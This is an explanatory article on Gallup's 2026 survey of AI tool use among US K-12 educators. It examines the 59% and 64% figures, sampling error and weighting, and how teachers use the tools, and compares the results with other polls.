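# Gallup's October 2026 finding that 59% of US K-12 educators used AI tools

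## What did Gallup find in October 2026?

On 14 October 2026 the American polling company Gallup reported that 59% of K-12 educators in the United States had used AI tools during the 2025-26 school year. Of those who had, 64% said the tools gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. K-12 covers kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18. Gallup ran the survey with the Walton Family Foundation and The Mattering Institute. Brenan (2026) presented the AI results in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*.

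The 64% figure covers only the educators who used AI tools. Among everyone Gallup surveyed, about 38% used the tools and felt they had gained time for the work they care about. The rest either did not use AI tools or used them without feeling that gain.

### The survey and the people behind it

Gallup surveyed 1,952 educators between 28 July and 14 August 2026, according to *AI Gave Teachers Time Back. Who Gets to Keep It?* (Utecht, 2026). Jeff Utecht, an education consultant, went through the answers about AI one by one two weeks after Gallup released them. The respondents all belong to the Gallup Panel, whose members Gallup recruits by random selection and surveys repeatedly. The survey took place during or near the summer break, so the educators were looking back on a school year that had already ended.

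Gallup has run opinion polls for more than 90 years, and it also sells research and workplace advice. The Walton Family Foundation is the charity of the family that founded the retailer Walmart. It works on education, the environment and its home region around Bentonville, Arkansas. In May 2026 it announced more than $220 million in active grants to improve reading and math from kindergarten to grade 8, according to the foundation's *Newsroom*. Its work also covers classroom technology. *Teachers*, the foundation's running list of its work on the profession, includes an August 2025 entry titled "How AI Helps Teachers Build Capacity and Reinvest in Students".

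Like the other partner, the Mattering Institute was already promoting a cause before the survey began. It advises employers and universities on mattering, the feeling of being valued and adding value to others. It tells prospective clients that employees who feel their organization cares about them are four times as engaged.

The survey is the latest in Teaching for Tomorrow, a series Gallup and the foundation began in the fall of 2024 to study the working lives of American teachers. In the first report, Gallup put the K-12 system at nearly 4 million teachers and roughly 50 million students. For that round, Gallup surveyed 1,989 public school teachers using a panel that belongs to RAND, a nonprofit research organization. The results were mixed, as the title of EdSurge's *Most Teachers Are Satisfied With Their Workplace, but They’re Still Burned Out* (2025) indicates. Gallup's *New Survey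 Reveals Teachers’ Concerns About College and Career Readiness Among Students* (2025) reported that only 21% of high school educators thought their college-bound students were "very prepared" to succeed, and 10% thought so of students going straight to work.

The series first covered AI a few months later, in June 2025, when Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reported that six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for their work that school year. The next reports covered other pressures on the job. In March 2026, Walton Family Foundation's *New Report Shows Many Teachers Rely on Second Jobs* (2026) reported that 71% of teachers held at least one second job. In May, the foundation's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026) reported on 2,069 public school teachers, again from RAND's panel. Fewer than half of them thought the usual expectations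 for excellent teaching were fully realistic.

AI is a minor topic in the October 2026 report, *The Mattering Gap Among K-12 Educators*. Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Educator Research*, which introduces the report, describes a study of how educators experience mattering at work and what strengthens it. The three results Gallup highlighted there concern feeling valued, helping students and creative work in class. The Walton Family Foundation led its announcement with the finding that only one in three educators feel they matter a great deal at school. The survey's focus on what makes educators feel that they matter helps explain why Gallup wanted to know about "the parts of the job that matter most", a phrase that would be odd in an ordinary survey about technology.

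### Who counts as an educator

In the earlier rounds, Gallup surveyed public school teachers. In October 2026 it reported on "K-12 educators", and both Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation left out the word "public" when they summarized the results. Gallup's introduction to the report doesn't list the jobs that the term covers. The terms also vary. Gallup describes its partnership with the foundation as a study of "teachers", Brenan put "Teachers" in the title of the AI article, and the foundation wrote in its press release of undervalued "staff".

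A broad definition of "educator" could change what Gallup's 59% means. When the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,019 K-12 educators for IBM in July 2026, it included school and district leaders, curriculum specialists and other professionals who do not work in a classroom. Only 626 of the 1,019, or about 61%, were classroom teachers, according to the sample sizes in Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026). If Gallup used a similar definition, its 59% includes many people who do not teach classes, such as principals who draft newsletters with a chatbot. "Educators" is therefore a safer word than "teachers" for these results, although much of the commentary, including Utecht's, uses the two interchangeably.

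### The two questions about AI

The headline figures come from two questions, both of which Utecht paraphrases. In the first, Gallup asked whether educators had used AI tools during the 2025-26 school year, with chatbots and adaptive learning systems as examples. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes replies to typed requests. An adaptive learning system is software that chooses a pupil's next exercise based on how the pupil did on previous ones. Idaho Education News, summarizing a 2023 RAND study of the AI tools teachers use, gave i-Ready and Khan Academy as examples.

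The question groups very different tools together. Both i-Ready and Khan Academy were in American classrooms years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A teacher who has never used a chatbot could truthfully answer yes because their class uses i-Ready. So could a teacher who drafts worksheets with ChatGPT but never lets pupils use it. Someone who thinks of i-Ready as just "the math program" might answer no. The 59% therefore combines student-facing AI, which pupils use themselves, with AI that only educators use, and the proportions can't be worked out from the total.

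Gallup also counted any use at all, so the 59% includes educators who tried a chatbot once during the school year as well as those who used one every day. Many of them may be occasional users. In Gallup's 2025 survey, six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for work, but only about three in ten did so at least weekly.

In the second question, Gallup asked only AI users how the tools had affected the time they had for the parts of teaching that matter most to them. They could answer that AI had given them a lot more time, given them somewhat more, made no difference, or left them with less. Gallup did not ask them to estimate hours.

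Gallup also let each educator decide which parts of the job matter most. Utecht adds "such as working with students" to the phrase, and elsewhere shortens it to time for kids. That is probably what most educators had in mind, given that 85% of those in the same survey said that helping a student through something difficult makes them feel they matter a great deal. But the one-sentence summary of the result in *Education*, Gallup's index of research on schools, doesn't mention students. An educator who loves designing lessons and used the saved time to design more would count in the 64%, as would one who used it to help a struggling reader.

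There is a further wrinkle, which is that the second question rolls two events into one. For AI to give someone more time for valued work, it first has to save time somewhere, and then that time has to go to the valued work and not to something else. Take a teacher who saves an hour a week by having a chatbot write quizzes:

- If the hour goes to tutoring a pupil who is behind, and tutoring is what the teacher values, the right answer is "more time".
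- If the school fills the hour with a new form, the right answer is "no effect", even though AI saved the hour.
- If the teacher goes home an hour earlier, the right answer is again "no effect", strictly speaking, though plenty of teachers would call that the best outcome of the lot.

So the 64% is a different measure from the share of users for whom AI saves time. That share could well be higher, since some who answered "no effect" may have saved time and spent it elsewhere. But respondents do not read survey questions this closely, and some who got home earlier will have ticked "more time" anyway.

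### The answers, and what they come to among all educators

Gallup's summary reports that 59% of educators used AI tools and that 64% of those users said they had more time for what matters most. Utecht breaks this down further, reporting that 13% of AI users said they had a lot more time, 51% said somewhat more, 29% said AI had no effect and 7% said it left them with less time. The first two figures add up to Gallup's 64%, and all four add up to 100%.

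Multiplying each of these percentages by 0.59, the proportion of educators who used AI tools, converts it to a share of all educators. For example, the 64% of AI users who gained time were about 38% of all educators (0.59 × 64% = 37.8%).

| Effect on time for the work that matters most | Share of AI users | Share of all educators |
|---|---|---|
| A lot more time | 13% | 8% |
| Somewhat more time | 51% | 30% |
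| No effect | 29% | 17% |
| Less time | 7% | 4% |
| Did not use AI tools | – | 41% |

Gallup rounds its percentages before publishing them, so the products are slightly imprecise. The lowest values that round to 59% and 64%, which are 58.5% and 63.5%, would give 37%, and the highest would give 38%. The usual sampling error adds to this uncertainty.

Four in five of the users who gained time chose "somewhat more" over "a lot more". Only about one in eight AI users, or one in thirteen educators, chose "a lot more". The 64% figure combines both answers, so it seems too coarse to show that AI is transforming the typical teacher's week.

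However, only 7% of AI users said they lost time. That is about 80 of the roughly 1,150 AI users in the sample of 1,952, though the exact count depends on how Gallup weighted the answers. Users who gained time outnumber those who lost it by about nine to one, and they would still be a clear majority if every "no effect" answer were counted as a loss. Utecht suspects that the tools were badly designed or that teachers weren't trained to use them. That is plausible, but Gallup's respondents didn't say so. Time spent checking a chatbot's mistakes could also explain the losses.

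Any claim about what AI has done for American educators as a whole has to include the 41% who did not use AI tools, for whom it has so far done nothing. But this does not mean that the tools failed them, and Gallup could not ask them how the tools had affected their time. It is also not safe to assume that 64% of them would gain time if they started using AI. The educators who saw a use for AI in their own work presumably adopted it first, and a gym teacher or kindergarten aide who has not adopted it may be right that it would not help much. If so, the share of users who gain time would fall as the tools spread to people with less to gain, unless the tools improve fast enough to offset this.

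## How reliable are the 59% and 64% figures?

Sampling error could have moved Gallup's 59% by two or three points and its 64% by three or four. Even with errors of that size, it would still be true that more than half of educators used AI tools and that most of those users felt they had gained time. The bigger doubts are about what respondents took "AI tools" to mean, and whether they could judge in August how the tools had affected their working time over the previous school year.

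### How Gallup found its educators

Gallup began recruiting members for the Gallup Panel in 2004 and tries to keep at least 100,000 of them active (Gallup, 2022). It picks telephone numbers and home addresses at random and invites the people it reaches. The Panel is therefore probability-based, meaning that every household had a known probability of selection. This lets statisticians estimate how far a result is likely to be off by chance.

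The alternative is an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer, often after seeing an online advertisement. Gallup points out in comparing the two methods that nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in an opt-in panel. The difference matters more than usual for a survey about AI, because teachers who sign up for online surveys probably spend more time with computers than their colleagues. Gallup tells prospective clients that it can also reach its own panel members by mail, phone and text message, which helps keep people who avoid the web in the Panel.

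Gallup invites people at random, but many decline to join its panel, and some members ignore any given questionnaire. Gallup corrects for this by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less. Its standard targets are the gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region of American adults, taken from the Current Population Survey, a monthly federal survey of households. Most educators are women, and nearly all teachers have degrees, so a sample of educators needs its own targets. Gallup allows for such adjustments in particular studies.

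If AI users were more likely to complete the survey than non-users of the same age in the same region, the 59% is too high, and weighting on age or region can't correct it. This is somewhat less of a concern because the survey was mainly about whether educators feel valued, which gave AI enthusiasts no special reason to answer.

Gallup does not define "educators" when introducing the report, so it is unclear whether principals, counselors, classroom aides or private-school staff took part.

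The size of the Panel suggests, but doesn't prove, that "educators" includes people in school jobs other than teaching. Nearly 4 million teachers are about 1.5% of roughly 267 million American adults, so a panel of 100,000 to 110,000 people that mirrored the adult population would contain about 1,500 to 1,650 teachers. Gallup got answers from 1,952 educators. The difference could also arise because the Panel has more than its share of teachers, since people with degrees tend to join survey panels more readily than others, or because the Panel has grown.

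If the survey defined "educator" broadly, the rate for teachers alone could be lower than 59%. If a quarter of the respondents were not teachers and their rate of AI use was 10 points above the teachers' rate, the figure for teachers would be 56.5%. If about 39% were not classroom teachers, as in Morning Consult's survey, and the gap was 20 points, it would be about 51%. Only fairly extreme assumptions would put the figure below half, but 59% is still an approximate figure for teachers.

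### The margin of error

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people who answered the question. If Gallup repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure.

The margin of error for the 59% is 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/1,952), or about 2.2 points either way. The 64% is based only on the roughly 1,150 AI users, so its margin is larger, at about 2.8 points. In a subgroup of 300 people the margin can reach 5.7 points, so Utecht's breakdown by age is much less precise than the headline figure.

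Weighting widens all of these margins. If half the respondents count as 0.5 of a person each and the other half as 1.5, three-quarters of the result comes from half the respondents, so chance differences in who those respondents are matter more. Statisticians call the resulting increase in the estimate's variance the design effect. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is 1 plus the variance of the weights when their average is 1. In this example the variance of the weights is 0.25 and the design effect is 1.25, so 1,952 weighted answers are about as informative as 1,562 unweighted ones. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect, or about 12%.

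Gallup's introduction to the October report gives no margin of error, but an earlier round is a rough guide. Gallup published a margin of 2.3 points for its first survey of 1,989 public school teachers. Simple random sampling would give 2.2 points for a 50% result, where the margin is widest. Dividing 2.3 by 2.2 and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.1, which is small. However, that sample came from RAND's panel of teachers, and a sample of educators drawn from a general panel might need heavier weights. The table shows how much difference heavier weights would make.

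| Design effect | Margin on the 59% | Margin on the 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (simple random sample) | ±2.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| 1.1 (as in the earlier survey) | ±2.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| 1.5 | ±2.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| 2.0 | ±3.1 points | ±3.9 points |

Even with a design effect of 2, the range is about 56% to 62% for the 59% figure and 60% to 68% for the 64% figure, both well above half. Comparing two surveys is less reliable because each has its own sampling error. If both are about this size, a difference of less than three points could easily be due to chance.

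### What respondents counted as using AI

A margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling, and other errors can be far larger. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, found that 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024-25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). That is 26 points above Gallup's figure for a later year, which is too large a gap to come from sampling chance between surveys of any normal size. Asking different people different questions can easily produce a gap that large.

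The obvious weakness in Gallup's question is the ambiguous phrase "adaptive learning systems." In the 2023 RAND study that Idaho Education News summarized, the "AI tools" teachers most often used included Google Classroom, which many know simply as a place to post assignments. A respondent who defines AI that broadly will say yes to almost any question about using it. Gallup's 2025 question also named adaptive learning systems, so the ambiguity is not new.

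It isn't clear whether naming adaptive systems in the question raises or lowers the total. The example prompts people to count software they would otherwise have forgotten, which raises the figure, but some respondents will skip past it and still under-report. A pollster could measure how much of the 59% comes from this older software by asking half the sample about chatbots alone, asking the other half the present question, and comparing the results.

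The 59% also includes educators who used AI only rarely. If educators in 2026 divided between weekly and occasional use as teachers did in Gallup's 2025 survey, about 31% of all educators used AI weekly and 28% used it less often. This split is a guess, since habits may have changed in a year. Still, someone who takes 59% as the share of educators who rely on AI tools could be overestimating that share by about a factor of two.

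Memory errors also make the figures less reliable. An educator answering in early August had to think back to the previous September or even August. Someone who tried a chatbot once in October and disliked it may have forgotten, which would lower the figure. But people also misremember when things happened. A teacher who first used a chatbot in July 2026, while planning for the autumn, could mistakenly count it as use during the school year, which would raise the figure. Holding the survey in late summer makes that mistake more likely. These errors mostly affect occasional users, who may be a large part of the total, because people are unlikely to forget a tool they use every day.

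### What the 64% can and can't show

All of these problems also affect the 64% figure, because Gallup used answers to the first question to decide who was asked the second. Gallup also did not measure hours, and Utecht, who welcomed the result, concedes that feeling one has more time "is not the same thing as a time study." The second question asked people to compare their actual year with an imagined one in which they never used AI but everything else was the same.

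It is hard for teachers to judge how much AI has changed their own workload. A teacher in her second year with the same course might have freer evenings partly because she can reuse last year's lessons, but overstate AI's effect by crediting the chatbot she has just started using, since it is the more noticeable change. A colleague who saves two hours a week with AI but spends them teaching an extra class might understate its effect by reporting none, although he would have been worse off without it. Without a comparison group of similar educators who did not use AI, there is no way to tell how far such errors cancel out. A randomized trial provides that group by choosing at random who gets the tool.

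The errors may lean toward "more time". People who chose a tool, learned it and perhaps recommended it to colleagues have some motive to believe it was worth the effort. Most of those who reported gaining time chose "somewhat more time", a mild answer that someone might pick on a vague good impression. The answer options may also have favored gains, since Utecht lists two degrees of gaining time but a single figure for losing it. This would be a bias if Gallup offered only one option for reporting a loss, but not if it offered two and Utecht merged them.

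The 64% figure is decent evidence that AI tools more often help than hinder the people who use them, but poor evidence of how much they help. For the share who truly gained time to fall below half of AI users, more than 14 of every 64 people who reported a gain, or over a fifth, would have to be mistaken, with nobody mistaken in the other direction. That is a lot of error, but not an absurd amount for a question this loose. For losses to outnumber gains, the great majority of people who reported a gain would have to be wrong, which seems far-fetched.

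The other worry is selection. Some educators never see a reason to start using AI, and others try it, get nothing from it and stop, which leaves the satisfied ones. Gallup's broad definition of use reduces this problem. A teacher who tried a chatbot in September and gave up by October still counts as a user for 2025-26, so Gallup still asked her the question about time. A survey of current users would have left her out. But anyone who gave up before the school year began is among Gallup's 41% of non-users, along with everyone who never tried AI.

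Gallup's data can only put limits on the share of educators who would benefit if all of them used the tools. If the 38% of educators who reported a gain were right, that share could range from 38%, if no non-users gained, to 79%, if all of them did. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and probably below 64% if the early adopters had the most to gain.

Selection may also occur among the users themselves. Gallup reported that in the 2025 survey, teachers who used AI at least weekly were often twice as likely as less frequent users to say that it made their work much better. Practice may bring the benefit, or teachers who see a benefit may keep using AI every week while others use it less. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. Schools should urge reluctant teachers to persevere if practice brings the benefit, but leave them alone if it doesn't.

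### Does the funder matter?

The Walton Family Foundation, which paid for this research, takes sides in education debates. It has long been a major backer of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and it promotes AI as a way to save teachers time. In March 2026, Big Education Ape's *Nothing Says 'We Care About Teachers' Like a Gallup Poll* attacked an earlier survey in the series over its funding. The blog compared the survey with one by the California Teachers Association, a teachers' union, and said the two sponsors come away with "very different bedtime stories about American schools."

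A funder can shape what the public hears without tampering with answers, by helping to choose the questions and deciding which results to promote. For example, Gallup reported from the 2025 survey that teachers who used AI weekly saved 5.9 hours a week. The Walton Family Foundation's *Six Weeks* page, which collects material on giving teachers time back, attributes that saving to "teachers using AI" and doesn't mention that the figure covers only weekly users. This wording roughly doubles the group the figure applies to.

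Gallup publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to check much of its work. Its May 2026 report has a methodology section, and the company names its panels, sample sizes and survey dates. It also reports results that are unfavorable to classroom AI. In the 2025 survey, 28% of teachers opposed AI tools in the classroom, as The 74, a nonprofit education news site, noted, and more teachers agreed about AI's risks to students than about its benefits. In 2026, Gallup found that fewer than one in ten teachers had formal guidance on using AI for any specific task.

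An organization that wants AI in schools can still use one of these unwelcome findings, the shortage of guidance, to argue for more training and investment. Teachers' fears for their students are harder to use that way, so Gallup's decision to publish them is stronger evidence that it did not report selectively.

Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers for NPR, and many said they were using AI to save time, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). A majority also worried that AI was making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves. The Ipsos results make it unlikely that Gallup's favorable result is due to who paid for its survey. They are much weaker evidence that AI actually saves teachers time, because Ipsos, like Gallup, relied on teachers' own reports.

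## Is teachers' use of AI still growing, and why do surveys disagree?

In spring 2025 Gallup found that 60% of teachers had used an AI tool for their work that school year. In summer 2026 it found that 59% of educators had used AI tools in the following school year. Growth may well have stopped, as these figures and a longer series of surveys suggest, but Gallup changed too much between its two surveys for the comparison to be conclusive. Other pollsters have reported figures as high as 85%, at least partly because some of them defined use much more loosely.

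### Gallup's two figures

Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* reports that Gallup got the 60% from a web survey of 2,232 teachers between 18 March and 11 April 2025. The teachers came from RAND's American Teacher Panel, which contains only public school teachers. For the 59%, Gallup used its own general-purpose panel and surveyed "educators", who may not all be teachers. Including other staff could hide a fall in teachers' use if, for example, principals use AI more than teachers do, or hide a rise if aides use it less.

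Changing panels can alter results a great deal, as Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) illustrates. Ipsos polled teachers from opt-in samples in 2018 and 2019, but by 2023 it had switched to a panel that it recruits at random. The share of its respondents who worked in grades 6 to 8 rose from 12% in 2019 to 27% in 2023. American schools did not change that much in four years, so most of the jump must have come from how Ipsos found and questioned its teachers. Ipsos warns readers to allow for the switch when they look at trends. Gallup's change was milder, since both of its panels recruit at random, but Gallup also changed the population it surveyed.

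Gallup also conducted its spring 2025 survey about two months before the school year ended, so it missed anyone who first tried a chatbot in May. It conducted the 2026 survey after the year had ended, which should have raised the later figure slightly.

The questions may also have differed, although Gallup gave the same examples of AI tools both times. In 2025 it asked teachers about use for work and about nine specific tasks, such as making worksheets. A list like that can remind people of uses they had forgotten. The published summaries of the 2026 result mention only use during the school year, without specifying work. If Gallup dropped the list, that alone would probably lower the 2026 figure, and if it let people count personal use, that would raise it.

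Even if Gallup had changed nothing about its survey, a one-point difference would be weak evidence of a change in AI use. The margin of error on the difference between two separate surveys is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes. That gives 3.0 points here, so AI use could have fallen by about four points between the two years or risen by about two. The margin rises to about 3.5 points if weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Gallup's survey of early 2026.

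In May 2026, the Walton Family Foundation repeated Gallup's 2025 result, writing that "six in 10 teachers report using AI for work" in a press release announcing a survey from February and March 2026. The figure could easily be mistaken for a new measurement, but Ash and Senseman credited it to "prior research" in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. A chart showing 60%, 60% and 59% would therefore count one survey twice. Gallup used RAND's panel again for the 2026 survey, so a new figure from it would have been much easier to compare with the 2025 result.

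### The rise and the plateau

The EdWeek Research Center, the research arm of the trade publication Education Week, has the more useful series. It counts teachers who say they use AI tools "a little", "some" or "a lot". *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) put the share at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The first figure dates from December 2023 and the last from July 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

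In November 2026, Langreo (2026) reported in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that educators' use had "held steady over the past year". If use began that year close to the 61% of July 2025, about six in ten teachers were still using AI, close to Gallup's 59%.

Even if use "held steady," it could have risen or fallen by a few points over the past year without the center detecting it. *Teacher AI Training Is Rising Fast* (Langreo, 2025) reports on another of the center's surveys, which questioned 693 educators in autumn 2025, and Education Week (2026) reports on one of 651 teachers in February and March 2026. If the samples were about that size, the margin of error is just under four points on a figure of 61% and about five points on a change between two surveys. The dip from 34% to 32% could therefore easily be chance, but the 29-point jump between 2024 and 2025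 is too large for chance to explain.

Langreo asked people who train and support teachers what had caused that jump. They said that more teachers had received training, that teachers were looking for help with heavy workloads, and that companies had built AI into products schools already used. Google, Microsoft, Canva and Khan Academy have all added generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

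The last of these explanations complicates the whole series, because changes in products can move the share of "users" up or down even when teachers' habits barely change. A teacher who made posters in Canva in 2023 and still makes them there in 2025 may now count as an AI user, although she never decided to take up AI. Another may use the same feature without realizing that it is AI and answer no. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, a nonprofit that trains teachers, told Langreo that "the real story is in the definitions" and wondered what "a little" use looks like in practice.

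Use may have plateaued because most of the teachers who were willing to try AI had already done so. In the January article, Langreo also reported that 21% of teachers had never used AI and did not plan to. If that figure comes from the same survey as the 61%, the remaining 18% were neither using AI nor ruling it out. If all of them had started, use would have reached 79%. More recent answers also suggest limited enthusiasm. When the center asked teachers in early 2026 how eager they were to learn about integrating AI into their teaching, 13% said "not at all" and 24% said "slightly", Education Week reported.

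Teachers' doubts about AI are a weak explanation for the plateau, because many teachers who have doubts evidently use it anyway. Ipsos found in spring 2026 that only 9% of teachers thought AI had a positive impact on K-12 education, while 40% thought the impact was negative and about half saw a mix. But 62% of the same teachers had used AI for their work. Even if all of the 9% were users, 53% of teachers had used AI but didn't think its overall impact was positive.

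### Why some surveys report 80% or more

The Center for Democracy & Technology's 85% is for 2024-25, the same school year as Gallup's 60%, so growth can't explain the gap. Three surveys by or for companies that sell to schools also produced high figures:

- Morning Consult, working for the technology company IBM, found in July 2026 that 84% of educators had experience using AI tools.
- The educational publisher HMH put the share of educators who incorporate AI tools into their workflow at 80% in 2026, according to HMH's *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past*.
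- TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, also arrived at 80%, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026).

The table lists these figures alongside the lower ones and includes RAND's estimate of about 18% for 2023 to show how recent the growth is.

| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2023 | Teachers | Using AI for teaching | About 18% |
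| EdWeek Research Center, from Education Week | December 2023 | Teachers | Using AI tools at least "a little" | 34% |
| EdWeek Research Center, from Education Week | July 2025 | Teachers | Using AI tools at least "a little" | 61% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology, from GovTech | 2024-25 school year | Teachers | Used AI that school year | 85% |
| Gallup, from Ash | March-April 2025 | 2,232 public school teachers, probability-based panel | Used an AI tool for work that school year | 60% |
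| Ipsos for NPR | April-May 2026 | 545 teachers, probability-based panel | Ever used AI for work as a teacher | 62% |
| Morning Consult for IBM | July 2026 | 1,019 educators, online | Has experience using AI tools | 84% |
| Gallup, from Brenan | July-August 2026 | 1,952 educators, probability-based panel | Used AI tools in the 2025-26 school year | 59% |
| HMH | 2026 | 1,200 educators | Incorporates AI tools into workflow | 80% |
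| TPT, from THE Journal | 2026 | 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff worldwide | Ever used generative AI tools in the classroom | 80% |

Most results since 2025 fall either between 59% and 62% or between 80% and 85%. The exception is HMH's 2025 figure of 67%, which later rose to 80%. All three surveys in the table that used a probability-based panel are in the lower range.

Part of the gap between TPT's and Gallup's figures comes from people who tried AI and went no further. THE Journal reported that TPT's 80% consists of 58% who use AI regularly or occasionally and 22% who have tried it once or twice. Without the second group, TPT's figure would be about the same as Gallup's. The match is partly coincidental, because Gallup also counts someone who used a chatbot once, if that was during the school year. Asking whether people have *ever* used AI doesn't always produce a high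 figure. Ipsos set no time limit and still got only 62%.

Whether a survey counts personal use probably matters more. Morning Consult reported that 84% of educators and 65% of parents had experience using AI tools, and a question put to both groups is unlikely to have been about lesson planning. A teacher who has only asked ChatGPT for a recipe could truthfully claim such experience, but she should answer no to Ipsos, which asked about "work or tasks as a teacher". Morning Consult also lists a subgroup of 975 educators who "used AI", which is 96% of its sample before weighting and 12 points above its headline figure. Weighting could explain some of this difference, but Morning Consult seems to have applied two definitions of use within one survey.

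Personal use may also explain the 85% reported by the Center for Democracy & Technology. GovTech says these teachers used AI in the 2024-25 school year but does not say they used it for work. If the center counted any use, its figure and Gallup's could both be right. About a quarter of teachers would then be using AI only outside work, which seems believable for a technology this popular.

The surveys with high figures included people who don't teach, but that can't be the main reason their figures were higher. About 61% of Morning Consult's educators were classroom teachers. Even if all the others had used AI, about 74% of the teachers would also have had to use it for the total to reach 84%. Gallup found only 60% in 2025. The same calculation for TPT, where 81% of respondents were classroom teachers, gives at least 75%. These calculations ignore weighting, but only very heavy weights could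 explain the difference.

How the pollsters found their respondents probably does affect the results. Gallup and Ipsos used panels recruited at random. Morning Consult's description of its methods mentions online interviews and weighting but not random recruitment, so its respondents may have been volunteers, who are probably keener on technology than most. Online interviewing isn't itself the problem, since Gallup also ran its 2025 survey on the web. If TPT polled its own customers, its respondents already went online for teaching materials and would be quick to try a tool that writes them. No pollster has put the same question to both kinds of sample, so we can't say how many points the difference in recruitment adds.

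Whether a survey asks about AI use task by task or in a single question seems to make less difference. Gallup asked teachers about nine tasks in 2025, and Ipsos asked one yes-or-no question in 2026, but their results were only two percentage points apart. However, Ipsos had just asked the same teachers how many days a week they used AI for planning and during lessons, which would have reminded them of their AI use much as a short list of tasks would.

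Commercial interest can't fully explain why the surveys disagree. IBM, HMH and TPT all have a commercial interest in schools using technology, so it is reasonable to be wary of their figures, but the highest figure comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit with no AI products to sell to schools. The figures near 60% are the ones to use for a claim about how many American teachers use AI in their jobs, because Gallup in 2025 and Ipsos in 2026 asked randomly chosen teachers about exactly that.

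### Is use still growing?

To judge whether teachers' use of AI is growing, it is safer to compare each organization's figures with its own earlier ones than with another organization's. Comparing Gallup's 60% for 2025 with Morning Consult's 84% for 2026 would suggest a large increase, while comparing the Center for Democracy & Technology's 85% with Gallup's 59% would suggest a large drop.

Teachers' use of AI almost certainly grew up to 2025. The share of respondents using AI nearly doubled in EdWeek's surveys, and in HMH's it rose from 10% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Since then, EdWeek has found no growth, and Gallup's two surveys are at least consistent with that, but HMH reported a further rise of 13 points, to 80%. If HMH surveyed roughly 1,200 educators in both years, that rise is far too large to be due to chance.

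HMH's figures seem less reliable here. In 2023 HMH reported 10%, well below RAND's 18% and EdWeek's 34%, but by 2026 its figure was among the highest. It rose 70 points in those three years, while EdWeek's rose 27 before levelling off. HMH's question or its respondents seem to make its figures swing more widely than others. HMH's score for educators' self-rated knowledge, skill and comfort with AI also stayed at 66.0, the same as in 2025. That score would probably have risen if many more educators were using AI, although hesitant newcomers could have pulled the average down. On balance, the share of teachers who use AI for work has probably stayed near 60% since mid-2025. Slow growth of a few points a year is still possible, but another jump like the one between 2024 and 2025 is very unlikely.

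The share of teachers who use AI at all can level off while existing users use it more often. In spring 2025, 32% of teachers used AI at least weekly, according to Ash. A year later, 54% used it at least one day a week for lesson planning or administrative work, according to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking*. If the two figures were comparable, weekly use would have risen by more than two-thirds in a year.

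Gallup's and Ipsos's figures for weekly AI use probably aren't comparable. Gallup asked about each task separately, so its 32% could leave out a teacher who used AI every week but for different tasks, such as a quiz one week, a letter to parents the next and a worksheet the week after. Ipsos asked teachers for the average number of days they used AI per school week, from 0 to 5. A teacher who used it every other week had no accurate option and may have rounded up to 1.

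In Ipsos' full results, 22% of all the teachers surveyed entered exactly one day a week for planning and administrative work, and 31% entered two or more. If everyone who entered 1 was really an occasional user, the weekly share would be about 31%, almost the same as Gallup's figure a year earlier. If they all answered accurately, weekly use grew by about 22 points. The true increase is likely to be somewhere in between, because at least some of the teachers who entered 1 probably did use AI weekly. So teachers who already use AI probably use it more often than before, though nobody has yet measured by how much.

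## What do teachers use AI for, and who uses it most?

Teachers use AI mainly for lesson preparation, such as planning and writing materials. They use it much less for grading or teaching pupils directly. High school teachers and new teachers were among the heaviest users in 2025, and educators aged 60 and over used it least in 2026. Non-users give reasons ranging from having no time to learn the tools to believing that AI doesn't belong in schools.

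### The tasks

In spring 2025 Gallup asked teachers who had used AI how often they used it for each of nine tasks. The table shows eight of them. The last column divides each figure by 60%, the share of teachers who had used AI at all that school year.

| Task | All teachers who used AI for it at least monthly | As a share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to teach | 37% | 62% |
| Making worksheets or activities | 33% | 55% |
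| Modifying materials to meet students' needs | 28% | 47% |
| Administrative work | 28% | 47% |
| Making assessments | 25% | 42% |
| Grading | 16% | 27% |
| One-on-one instruction | 14% | 23% |
| Analyzing student data | 12% | 20% |

The eight figures for all teachers add up to 193%. Since 60% of teachers used AI, the average user used it for about three of these tasks (193 ÷ 60) at least once a month.

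Gallup also found that 32% of teachers used AI at least weekly for one or more tasks, 28% used it less often and 40% didn't use it. That 28% includes both teachers who used AI every month and teachers who had barely tried it. But 37% of teachers used AI at least monthly to prepare lessons, so at most 23% used it less than once a month. Most teachers who used AI in 2025 therefore used it at least monthly.

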